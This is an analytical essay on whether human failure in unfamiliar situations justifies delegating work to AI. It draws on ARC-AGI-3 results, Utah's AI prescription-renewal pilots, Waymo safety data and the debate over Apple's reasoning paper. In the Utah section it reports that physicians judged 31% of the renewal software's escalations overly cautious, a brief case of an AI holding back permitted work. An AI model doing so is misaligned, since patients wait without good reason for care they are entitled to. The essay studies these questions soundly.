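# Human performance under novelty as a standard for delegating work to AI

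## What the comparison with humans is about

People deciding whether to let an AI system do a job unsupervised often compare it with the human who does the job now. The comparison is fairly simple for routine work. It is harder in unfamiliar situations, where AI systems often do much worse than usual and humans do worse too. People disagree about what the human failures imply for trusting the AI.

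Airline pilots train to recover from a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The rule for recovering is simply to push the nose down, and pilots rehearse this in simulators, usually knowing that a stall is coming. A real stall comes without notice, and in simulator experiments pilots recover less well when they do not expect the stall.

The model's case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small hand-made video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the test, explains that the player gets no instructions and must work out the goal and the rules by exploring. One game, ls20, depends on key combinations. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reviewed 160 recorded runs in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and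 scored 0% on it. "The central object might be the ball," the model wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The Decoder adds that a human who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake, but gives no figures.

Both are cases of novelty, meaning a situation that differs, in a way that matters for the task, from those a person or system has practised or trained on. Machine learning researchers use a narrower term, "out-of-distribution", for an input that is unlike the data a model trained on.

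Autonomy means doing a task without a human approving each step or standing ready to take over. An agent (a model that can take actions through software) that works unwatched for three hours and then hands its output to a reviewer was autonomous for those three hours. The same model can be autonomous in one product but not in another. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, concludes that what users can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how it is deployed as well as on the model. All 12 types of failure in the study occurred at both autonomy levels it compared, so adding an approval step does not by itself make an arrangement safe.

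### The argument and the reply

The argument against letting AI work alone goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems fail under novelty, or at least fail far more often there than on familiar material.
2. Open-ended work contains novelty.
3. Anything that fails under novelty should not do work that contains novelty without a human watching.
4. So AI systems should not do open-ended work alone.

The best-known advocate of step 1 is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, says he has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and agents.)

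For step 2, ARC Prize lists what agents will meet in offices: unfamiliar websites, internal tools, forms and edge cases that nobody described in advance. Novelty can also appear halfway through a job that looked manageable at the start. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents tried to produce machine-learning papers without human help. Experts found their initial hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the experiments falsified them, and the agents then struggled to come up with a new approach.

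The reply is an objection to step 3, which usually goes unstated. Step 1 is still true if "humans" replaces "AI systems", and steps 2 and 3 do not mention AI. The same argument therefore implies that humans should not do open-ended work alone. Almost nobody believes this, since pilots, physicians and plumbers do it every day. By reductio ad absurdum, at least one of the premises is wrong or too broad. Steps 1 and 2 look fairly safe, so the problem is probably in step 3.

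One round of this exchange took place in June 2025, after researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes, and past a certain size the models' accuracy fell to zero. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of *n* disks between pegs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replied that its writer could almost certainly not write out 1,023 moves without a slip and would write a short program instead, as the models tend to. The writer added, "By the paper's logic, I lack 'generalizable reasoning.'" VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* recorded the same reply from others, who noted that people also falter on long logic puzzles, especially without pen and paper. Marcus, in *Seven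 replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, called this reply a "bait and switch" in which the industry promises machines that will revolutionize the world and then asks for credit because humans make errors too.

The form of the argument in this episode carries over to delegation, but most of the evidence doesn't. The dispute was about whether models reason, not whether to delegate work to them. The Tower of Hanoi is also a famous puzzle, so the difficulty came more from its length than from its being unfamiliar. Some of the failures were also misleading. The Alignment Forum post points out that the larger River Crossing puzzles in the Apple study have no solution. It also reports that one of the models, on larger Tower of Hanoi problems, said the task was too long to do by hand and supplied the correct algorithm before giving a wrong answer.

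If the reductio works, it shows only that failure under novelty cannot by itself bar AI from working alone. It doesn't settle whether any particular system is fit to do so, or what should replace step 3. One could require only that the AI fail no more often than people do. One could also argue that human failures are milder, for example because people notice when they are lost, so that a narrower version of step 3 rules out the AI but not the human. A third option is to deny that humans work alone in the relevant sense, since they have licences, supervisors and co-pilots.

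### Three kinds of human novelty

The claim that "humans fail under novelty too" is vague because it is unclear what counts as novel for a human. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out that people learn from a lifetime of varied experience rather than a finite, controlled training set, so there is no body of data from which a new case could deviate.

Their own solution, for pictures, is to let human performance define the scale. They take data from people who named objects in clean and distorted images, and score each distortion as

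Δ = (mean accuracy on distorted images − mean accuracy on clean images) / (standard deviation on clean images),

with every accuracy first put through a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The further Δ falls below zero, the further "out of distribution" the images are for people. Of 65 distortion conditions, 58 shifted accuracy significantly.

This is a sensible way to put humans and models on a common scale of difficulty, but it cannot support the "humans fail too" reply. It counts whatever people do badly on as novel, which makes the reply true by definition. Testing the reply requires a measure of novelty that does not depend on how well people perform. For working professionals, what they have trained for and practised provides a rough measure, which separates three situations.

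Sometimes a familiar event arrives at an unexpected moment. The stalled pilot, for example, has the skill but has trouble recognizing the event and recalling the skill in time. The evidence on people comes mostly from flight simulators. Models do not get startled, but the ARC-AGI-3 recordings show something loosely similar. In a game built on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then kept turning to theories about Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

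Rare or difficult cases within one's own field pose a different problem. A physician may see a disease she has read about once, or a common disease with an unusual set of symptoms. She has much of the relevant knowledge but no practised response. The evidence on this comes from studies that score physicians on hard diagnostic cases.

Experts can also face cases entirely outside their field, such as a cardiologist looking at a rash or a physicist forecasting an election. Researchers study how much of an expert's skill carries over to such cases. This is probably the nearest human counterpart to an out-of-distribution input, and ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to it, since nobody has professional experience with its games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation's testers saw each game once and had a single attempt at it.

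The differences matter because the reductio depends on our letting humans work alone. We let pilots fly although a stall might surprise them, but we don't let cardiologists perform brain surgery. Even strong evidence that experts do badly outside their specialty therefore supports the "humans fail too" reply less than the same failure rate inside a specialty would, because we often bar humans from working outside their specialty as well.

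### How far AI agents work alone in late 2026

The Breakout mistake is already dated, and so is the claim that AI cannot handle unfamiliar problems. In ARC Prize's review, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

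Figures from real work are lower and more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), of 18 November, estimates how often agents inside the company finish such work unaided:

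| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 46% in October (23% in March) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 35% in October (13% in March) |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

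METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities that are growing fast and getting harder to measure. A second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reports that the task length is about a human work week for frontier models and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did badly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

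Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling far shorter tasks than benchmark charts suggest. He attributes the gap partly to benchmarks favouring tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. If he is right, the gap is relevant to step 2, since the messier work that benchmarks underrepresent is a likely place to find novelty.

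It is also not obvious that better models will make step 1 false. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that larger models improve on many out-of-distribution problems, but argues that better models alone cannot solve others. A model cannot have trained on events that happened after its training ended. People have a similar limit, since they cannot practise on events that have not happened yet.

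### Which human?

Even if comparing AI with humans is right, somebody still has to choose the standard, which is the performance an AI system must match before anyone delegates the work to it. There are at least five candidates.

- The average worker. ARC Prize uses something like this. It tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and took as its baseline the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People who gave up do not count, so the bar is somewhat above the true average. The often repeated statement that humans solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. It does not mean that a typical person solves them all.
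- A competent worker. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's measure, timed people with relevant expertise in the field.
- The best available human. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, proposed comparing AI with the best person who could actually help in that place at that moment. In a teaching hospital that is a specialist. In a village at night it may be a neighbour with a first-aid certificate.
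- The person whom the AI would actually replace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organization that ran the test, and compared the results with what it expects of an employee. None of the six met that standard.
- A whole team with its procedures. An airliner has two pilots, checklists and air traffic controllers, and one of them may catch what another misses. Where the checks work, this is a much higher bar than any single pilot.

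The choice of which humans to compare with can decide whether a model meets the standard. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than ARC Prize's human baseline on 96% of levels, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the six models that fell short in Epoch's test. The tasks differed, but so did the people. ARC Prize used members of the public trying an unfamiliar game for the first time, while Epoch used staff doing the work they were hired for.

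Equipment also affects the comparison. The Alignment Forum post raises the question of why critics judge a bare language model when anyone using it for work would give it a code interpreter. The same question applies to testing people on puzzles without paper. ARC Prize ran Astra in another set-up where it could write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize declined to treat those runs as comparable with its human tests, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

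## The case that matching human failure rates is enough

Some people who fully accept the "humans fail too" reply conclude that if an AI system fails no more often than the people who do a job now, we should let it do the job alone, including the unfamiliar parts. Their main argument is that if we don't delegate the work, either people will do it and also make errors (physicians' wrong diagnoses do a great deal of harm), or no one will do it, which can be worse.

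On this argument, the AI's failure rate means little until we know what would happen without the AI. Suppose a share *q* of the people who need some service get it from a human and the rest get nothing. The expected harm per person is then

H = *q* × (harm rate with a human) + (1 − *q*) × (harm rate with no help),

and handing all the work to the AI reduces harm whenever the AI's own harm rate is below H. Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of every 1,000 patients who need a prescription renewed, 900 see a physician and 100 go without. Physicians harm 2 patients in 1,000, the AI would harm 3 in 1,000, and going without the drug harms 20 in 1,000.

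| Arrangement | Patients harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Physicians for 900, nothing for 100 | 3.8 |
| AI for all 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Physicians for 900, AI for 100 | 2.1 |

The AI in this example is 50% worse than a physician, but giving it all the work would still reduce harm. So where some people get no help at all, the AI may not need to match human failure rates. However, the arrangement in the last row would reduce harm further. The counterfactual argument is much stronger for work that nobody is doing than for work that a competent person already does.

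The same argument applies to novel cases. They raise the AI's harm rate, but they also raise the physician's, so an opponent of delegation has to show that they raise the AI's by more. Aviation and other regulated industries use a related test, called equivalent level of safety, when a new arrangement replaces an old one.

### Mollick's standard

Ethan Mollick set out the best-known version of the counterfactual argument in *The Best Available Human Standard*, published in 2023 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. His standard is stricter than matching human failure rates, since the AI has to do better than the person who could actually help. But that person may not be very good, so the standard is less demanding than it sounds.

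Mollick's first example is a co-founder for a new business. He reports that about a third of Americans had an idea for a startup in the previous five years, but fewer than half of them even researched it on the web. An experienced co-founder would help, but good ones are hard to find, and a bad choice can hurt the company. So Mollick spent 20 minutes with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It proposed ten business ideas. He picked a tool for organizing classrooms, and GPT-4 wrote a pitch and built a working mock-up of the website. It then played a high school teacher and raised objections to the product, which Mollick found useful, though not as good as interviewing a real teacher.

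His second example is a coach. Regular debriefs improve team performance by up to 25%, according to a meta-analysis he cites, but many teams hold them rarely or only after something goes wrong. Mollick and his colleagues wrote a prompt that makes GPT-4 lead a debrief, asking one question at a time and waiting for the team's answer.

Mollick says he has "only hints and intuitions" that AI beats the best available human in either example. He considers the risks manageable because people make the decisions and the AI walks them through the steps. Neither example therefore involves autonomy. He sees higher risks in education, health care and mental health, and wrote that the AI of the time could do none of them "well or safely, yet". But he said experts should study these uses quickly, because people were already using chatbots for all three and because for many people "the Best Available Human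 is nobody".

The essay supports trying AI as an adviser where human advice is scarce. Using the standard to justify autonomous AI work in medicine goes further than Mollick did and needs evidence that he did not claim to have.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot along these lines, in which software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce calls it the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

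The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which includes the company's proposal. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a national dispensing record and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It may renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a dose. It must refer complex cases and those outside guidelines to a physician.

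The agreement reduces human review in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes out, and for the next 1,000, the check comes after it has gone out. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters as evidence that the system was ready. Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, are among its authors. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the encounters, and its treatment plan agreed in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers rated the software's performance superior in 36.1% of cases. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Utah officials said the analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), it also convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions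 safely.

This is fairly weak evidence for the pilot's task. Urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, while the pilot deals with drugs that patients may have taken for years. The diagnoses differed in 95 of the 500 encounters but the treatment plans in only 4, so in at least 91 encounters the software and the clinician disagreed about the illness but agreed on the treatment. Perhaps many urgent-care complaints get much the same treatment whatever the exact diagnosis, or perhaps the study used a loose standard for matching plans. Either way, we can learn little from the 99.2% agreement on treatment about cases where a wrong diagnosis would lead to the wrong treatment. The proposal gives no separate result for rare or unusual cases.

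Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports more relevant evidence from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewer asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The software escalated the other 28% of requests, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review.

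About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between software and physicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". But a physician was approving every renewal during that time, so the record reflects the combined performance of the software and the physician.

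These numbers only partly show whether the software matches human failure rates, because they measure its agreement with physicians, who can be wrong too. If physicians are wrong on a share *e* of the renewals and the software disagrees with them on a share *d*, the software's error rate must lie between |*e* − *d*| and *e* + *d*, because the only choices are to renew or not, so exactly one of the two is wrong in each disagreement. Here *d* is 9%. If physicians were wrong 5% of the time (a made-up figure, since nobody in the pilot has measured it), the software's error rate could be anywhere from 4%, slightly better than the physicians, to 14%, nearly three times as bad.

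Higher agreement narrows this range, so agreement can be a reasonable test if the required rate is high enough. Utah set such a requirement in a second pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's comparison of the two programs, Legion must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. An AI that agrees with physicians 99% of the time has an error rate within one percentage point of theirs on the cases tested. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but gives no number. Doctronic's 91% would not meet Legion's requirement, and neither would the 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it.

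Even a strict standard covers only the cases that came up. If a particular complication occurs in one request in 1,000, it has a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250. The reviewers may also miss an unusual case that does appear, because they judged each renewal from information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about something important, the reviewers might not have known about it either.

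Defenders of the pilot can reply that the software doesn't have to handle strange cases, only to recognize them and call a physician. This is a good answer in principle, and the 28% escalation rate suggests that the software is fairly cautious. But it means that Utah is allowing autonomy only for routine cases, which is much less than the view claims, and it makes recognizing unusual cases the most important skill. The most relevant evidence on that skill is that the first physician wanted to know more about 9% of the recommended renewals, which the software had not escalated, although second reviewers mostly disagreed with the first. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more of the requests on which it was too cautious. This would help patients who waited for no good reason, but it could also let through some requests that the system now catches.

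Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that, as of October, a physician still had to approve every renewal the software proposed. A newer Utah pilot goes beyond renewals. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that chooses among eight acne creams and gels for people with no earlier prescription. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and for the next 400 only afterwards.

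### The double-standard argument

The pilot also set off a dispute about whether AI was being judged fairly. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program. The board, which the state had not consulted, objected that every refill calls for clinical reassessment: adjusting doses, watching for side effects and interactions, and confirming that the drug still works.

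The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician was reviewing every decision. That reason applies only to the current stage of the pilot. In the later stages, no physician looks at a renewal before the patient gets the drug.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made an argument that does apply to the later stages. Critics wanted Doctronic's software to have access to patients' full medical records. The Office answered that many human prescribers don't have that access either. Emergency physicians often rely on dispensing records or the patient's memory. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. In ordinary clinics, a covering clinician may work through a queue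 of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed without asking the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to have full records would therefore impose "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels".

According to this double-standard argument, which applies the "humans fail too" reply to a specific rule, we can't reject the AI for failing a test we don't hold people to. The argument works well against the licensing board's letter, because the letter describes how a physician ought to renew a prescription, and the relevant comparison is with how physicians actually do it. But the Office concedes that precise national data on how carefully physicians review renewals are limited, so the human side of the comparison is partly a guess.

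The Office acknowledges that there is sometimes good reason to treat software differently from clinicians. An emergency physician who lacks the records can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Software that exchanges text messages with a patient can do neither. The Office adds that old records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. It answers that the list of permitted drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, while letting them decline both. It also asked for extra checks on several riskier drugs and for the removal of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

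Defenders of AI often attribute double standards to algorithm aversion, psychologists' term for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the human alternative. If this is what drives opposition to delegation, the opposition is poor evidence that the AI is unfit. But the explanation assumes that the algorithm is better. That may be true for routine renewals, but nobody has shown it yet for unusual cases, where someone who distrusts the software may simply be responding to a lack of evidence.

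Someone can also accept equal standards and still oppose the pilots. According to HealthDay, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI which practises medicine alone should be "held to very high standards, just as humans are", but that he didn't think it could meet them.

### When the best available human is nobody

The most serious problem with the best available human standard is that it is lower where services are poor. The same software could fail the test in a city with good clinics and pass it in a county with no physician. People with the least access to care would then be the first to get care from machines that others would not accept.

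The standard can also reward neglect. If a health system stops replacing the physicians who retire, the best available human gets worse and the AI passes more easily without having improved. This is a concern in Utah, where preliminary figures from OPLR, the state office that reviews professional licensing, show the number of primary care physicians per 10,000 people falling by 14% between 2020 and 2024, while specialists rose by 18%. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of the hospital group Intermountain Health says that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035 and that training has not kept up. He offers this as a reason to use AI, but it could equally be a reason to train more people.

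Defenders reasonably answer that a patient who can't get a prescription renewal this week is not helped by a rule that she deserves a physician. If the software would leave her better off than going without, withholding it harms her without bringing about the equality the rule is meant to serve. The AI still has to beat doing nothing, and it could fail to, since bad medical advice can be worse than none. The standard also rises when services improve, provided that somebody reapplies it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more, which at least forces the state to reconsider.

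I find this answer convincing for an individual patient who really has no alternative, and much less so as a basis for state policy.

The missing step is to show that patients would otherwise get no care. The Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, but people without a regular provider may still be able to reach one. Doctronic says in its proposal that its users can see a licensed physician by video for $39, and that it has more than 100 such physicians in Utah. For patients who can afford the fee, the best available human is a physician on the same website.

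The figures for harm from missed medication need similar care. The Office cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their drugs as prescribed. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, but he included patients who can't afford the medicine, whom a faster renewal may not help, so the software could prevent only part of that 30%.

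Utah also can't yet say who uses the service. The Office acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among users and reports on its status page that it has no robust evidence of benefits so far. If most users had no other way to renew their prescriptions, the pilot resembles the last row of the table above, where the AI serves only people who would otherwise go without. If most could have asked their own physician, the software is mainly replacing physicians and has to be about as good as they are, including on unusual requests.

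## The case that human failure does not excuse AI failure

Nobody yet knows how often Doctronic's software fails on unusual requests, and we can't find out by learning that physicians fail on them too. The reply that humans fail too answers one objection to letting the AI work alone without giving a reason to allow it.

A drunk driver could likewise argue that we let sober people drive even though they sometimes crash, so the possibility of a crash isn't by itself enough reason to keep anyone off the road. This is true, but drunk drivers crash more often and are slower to correct their mistakes, so we still shouldn't let them drive.

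The harm that a worker does per decision is roughly

harm = *e* × *u* × *s*,

where *e* is the chance of an error, *u* is the chance that nobody corrects it in time, and *s* is the average harm from an uncorrected error. The reply shows only that *e* is above zero for humans as well as for AI. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a physician and an AI each make an error on one unusual case in ten, but the physician catches 90% of her errors in time and the AI catches half. If the errors are equally serious, the AI does five times as much harm. People who think the worst failures deserve extra weight would want more than this average.

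People who ask AI to match human failure rates can accept all of this. The disagreement with them is about how low those rates are and whether matching them is enough.

### Average-case and worst-case reliability

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alyssa Vance (2022) asked why AI had improved so quickly at language and images while self-driving cars kept disappointing people. Her main answer was that researchers score models on average-case performance, the share of test items they get right, while driving and many other jobs require human worst-case performance, or how rarely a person's mistakes lead to disaster.

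On MNIST, an easy test of reading handwritten digits, the best models misread about one digit in 1,000. The United States has around one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. Vance says these are rough estimates, but she is confident that humans are many orders of magnitude more reliable however the calculation is done.

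Several commenters objected that deaths are a poor measure of driver error. ArthurB pointed out that drivers can correct most wrong decisions with a later one. Shmi thought that humans probably have more near misses, such as drifting into the wrong lane, than an AI does, but fewer spectacular crashes.

Suppose drivers get one decision in 1,000 wrong, as the digit reader does, and so make an error every ten miles. Their death rate would still match Vance's figure if only one error in 10 million killed someone. So the death rate doesn't show that people make fewer errors than the models.

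Counting injuries also makes drivers look less reliable. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers on ordinary streets in the cities where it operates, adjusted for crashes not reported to the police. At 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 27 million leads to an injury crash, some 380 times the rate of Vance's fatal decisions. City streets are probably more dangerous than the average mile driven in America, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

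The objection weakens Vance's comparison with the digit reader more than her conclusion about jobs. Someone choosing a driver cares about how many people get hurt, and a driver who makes many small errors but corrects them may be safe. Still, the objection suggests that an AI has to match people's ability to recover from errors as well as their accuracy.

Recovery is especially useful under novelty. Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, wrote that when he sees something ahead that he doesn't understand, he slows down just in case. He thought a digit reader could similarly decline to answer on the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Ash Gray replied that getting a neural network to say "I don't know" meaningfully was still cutting-edge research. Gray later accepted that abstaining might work for digits but was less convinced about more complicated tasks.

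The commenters also disagreed about which drivers to count. The death rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or texting, and ArthurB thought the right standard was a rested, attentive driver. Douglas_Knight answered that if robots replace all drivers, they need only beat the average, including drunk drivers. But a robot taxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober.

### Driverless cars since 2022

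When Vance wrote her post, self-driving cars seemed to her "stuck in perpetual beta mode". In early 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with no human driver, which included two collisions serious enough to report to the police. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles, and Waymo gives these crash rates:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
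| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

In the last row, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports so that others can check it. The human benchmark leaves out freeways. Police records also miss many human crashes, and Waymo adjusts for this only in the first row, so the other two rows may understate its lead.

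Self-driving cars have still driven too few miles to test Vance's own measure. Human drivers average one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower.

Software now seems to be much better than the average driver at avoiding the more common kinds of crash. Vance expected AI to reach this level eventually. She also worried that commercial engineering would produce systems that are almost always safe but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Such a system could still have a good average safety record. A situation that came up once in ten million miles and injured someone every time would add only 0.1 to Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 per million miles.

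Waymo's cars have had trouble with some uncommon situations. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the company issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses with flashing red lights after slowing or stopping. In Austin, one car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

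Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of road. The system had identified that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had lost power, and one emergency vehicle had to wait 40 minutes. Stopping is usually sensible for one confused driver, but it works less well when many cars with the same software do it at once.

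These reports don't show that people handle such situations better, because they give no rates for human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses and drive into floods. California nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars entered stretches closed for roadworks, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026).

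### Whether machines should do better than people

Gary Marcus doesn't think matching people is enough. In June 2025, when defenders of reasoning models said that humans also fail long puzzles, Marcus agreed but replied, "We have every right to expect machines to do things we can't." He points out that a car can keep going long after a person is tired, and that a calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. In his earlier essay on the Apple paper, Marcus conceded that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. But people invented computers to do large, tedious calculations reliably, and he wants AI to combine that reliability with human adaptability. He adds that people often fail because they run out of memory, which is a poor excuse for a machine with gigabytes of it.

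The results Marcus was defending come from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per attempt. Some defenders of the models said the answers were too long to write out. Marcus accepted this for the largest puzzles, but pointed out that models also failed at the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes only 255 moves. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the research, told him that giving the models the algorithm didn't help.

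Marcus also complains, more practically, that some models succeeded with six disks but failed by eight. If success at one size is weak evidence of success at the next, users have to test every size. Someone deciding what to delegate has the same problem when an AI has done well on small jobs and the next job is slightly bigger.

The defenders' best answer is that the models can write a program instead. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models solved the 15-disk puzzle very accurately when allowed to answer with code. This source is shaky, since Marcus says in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that it began as a joke and contains mathematical errors. But he accepts that models can solve some of the puzzles with code. He counts this as a success for combining neural networks with conventional programs, and doubts that retrieving a known program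 helps much with new problems.

Other people thought Marcus was asking the wrong question. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted on the blog Daring Fireball, said he cared only whether the models have useful applications once you understand their limitations. The models have also improved since. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), which still calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled".

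Marcus's standard makes most sense where something more reliable than a person already exists. An ordinary program solves the Tower of Hanoi perfectly, so a language model that solves it only as well as people do is of little use. This is the counterfactual argument again, with a program instead of a person as the best available alternative. The argument is much weaker in novel situations, because programmers write conventional programs for situations they have foreseen. When they haven't foreseen the situation, the alternative to the AI is usually a person or nobody.

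### Fixed failure rates in safety engineering

Safety engineers often set a standard for a component without asking how well humans would do. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) describes the safety integrity levels used in several industries, roughly the failure rates each industry tolerates. In aviation, they range from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical. Lohn warns that this is a simplification and that some standards reject numerical failure rates for software.

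Carmakers choose a level by asking how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone could control it. For life-threatening injuries that people may not survive, the levels are as follows, with D the strictest:

| How often the situation arises | Simple to control | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rarely | None | None | A |
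| Rarely | None | A | B |
| Sometimes | A | B | C |
| Often | B | C | D |

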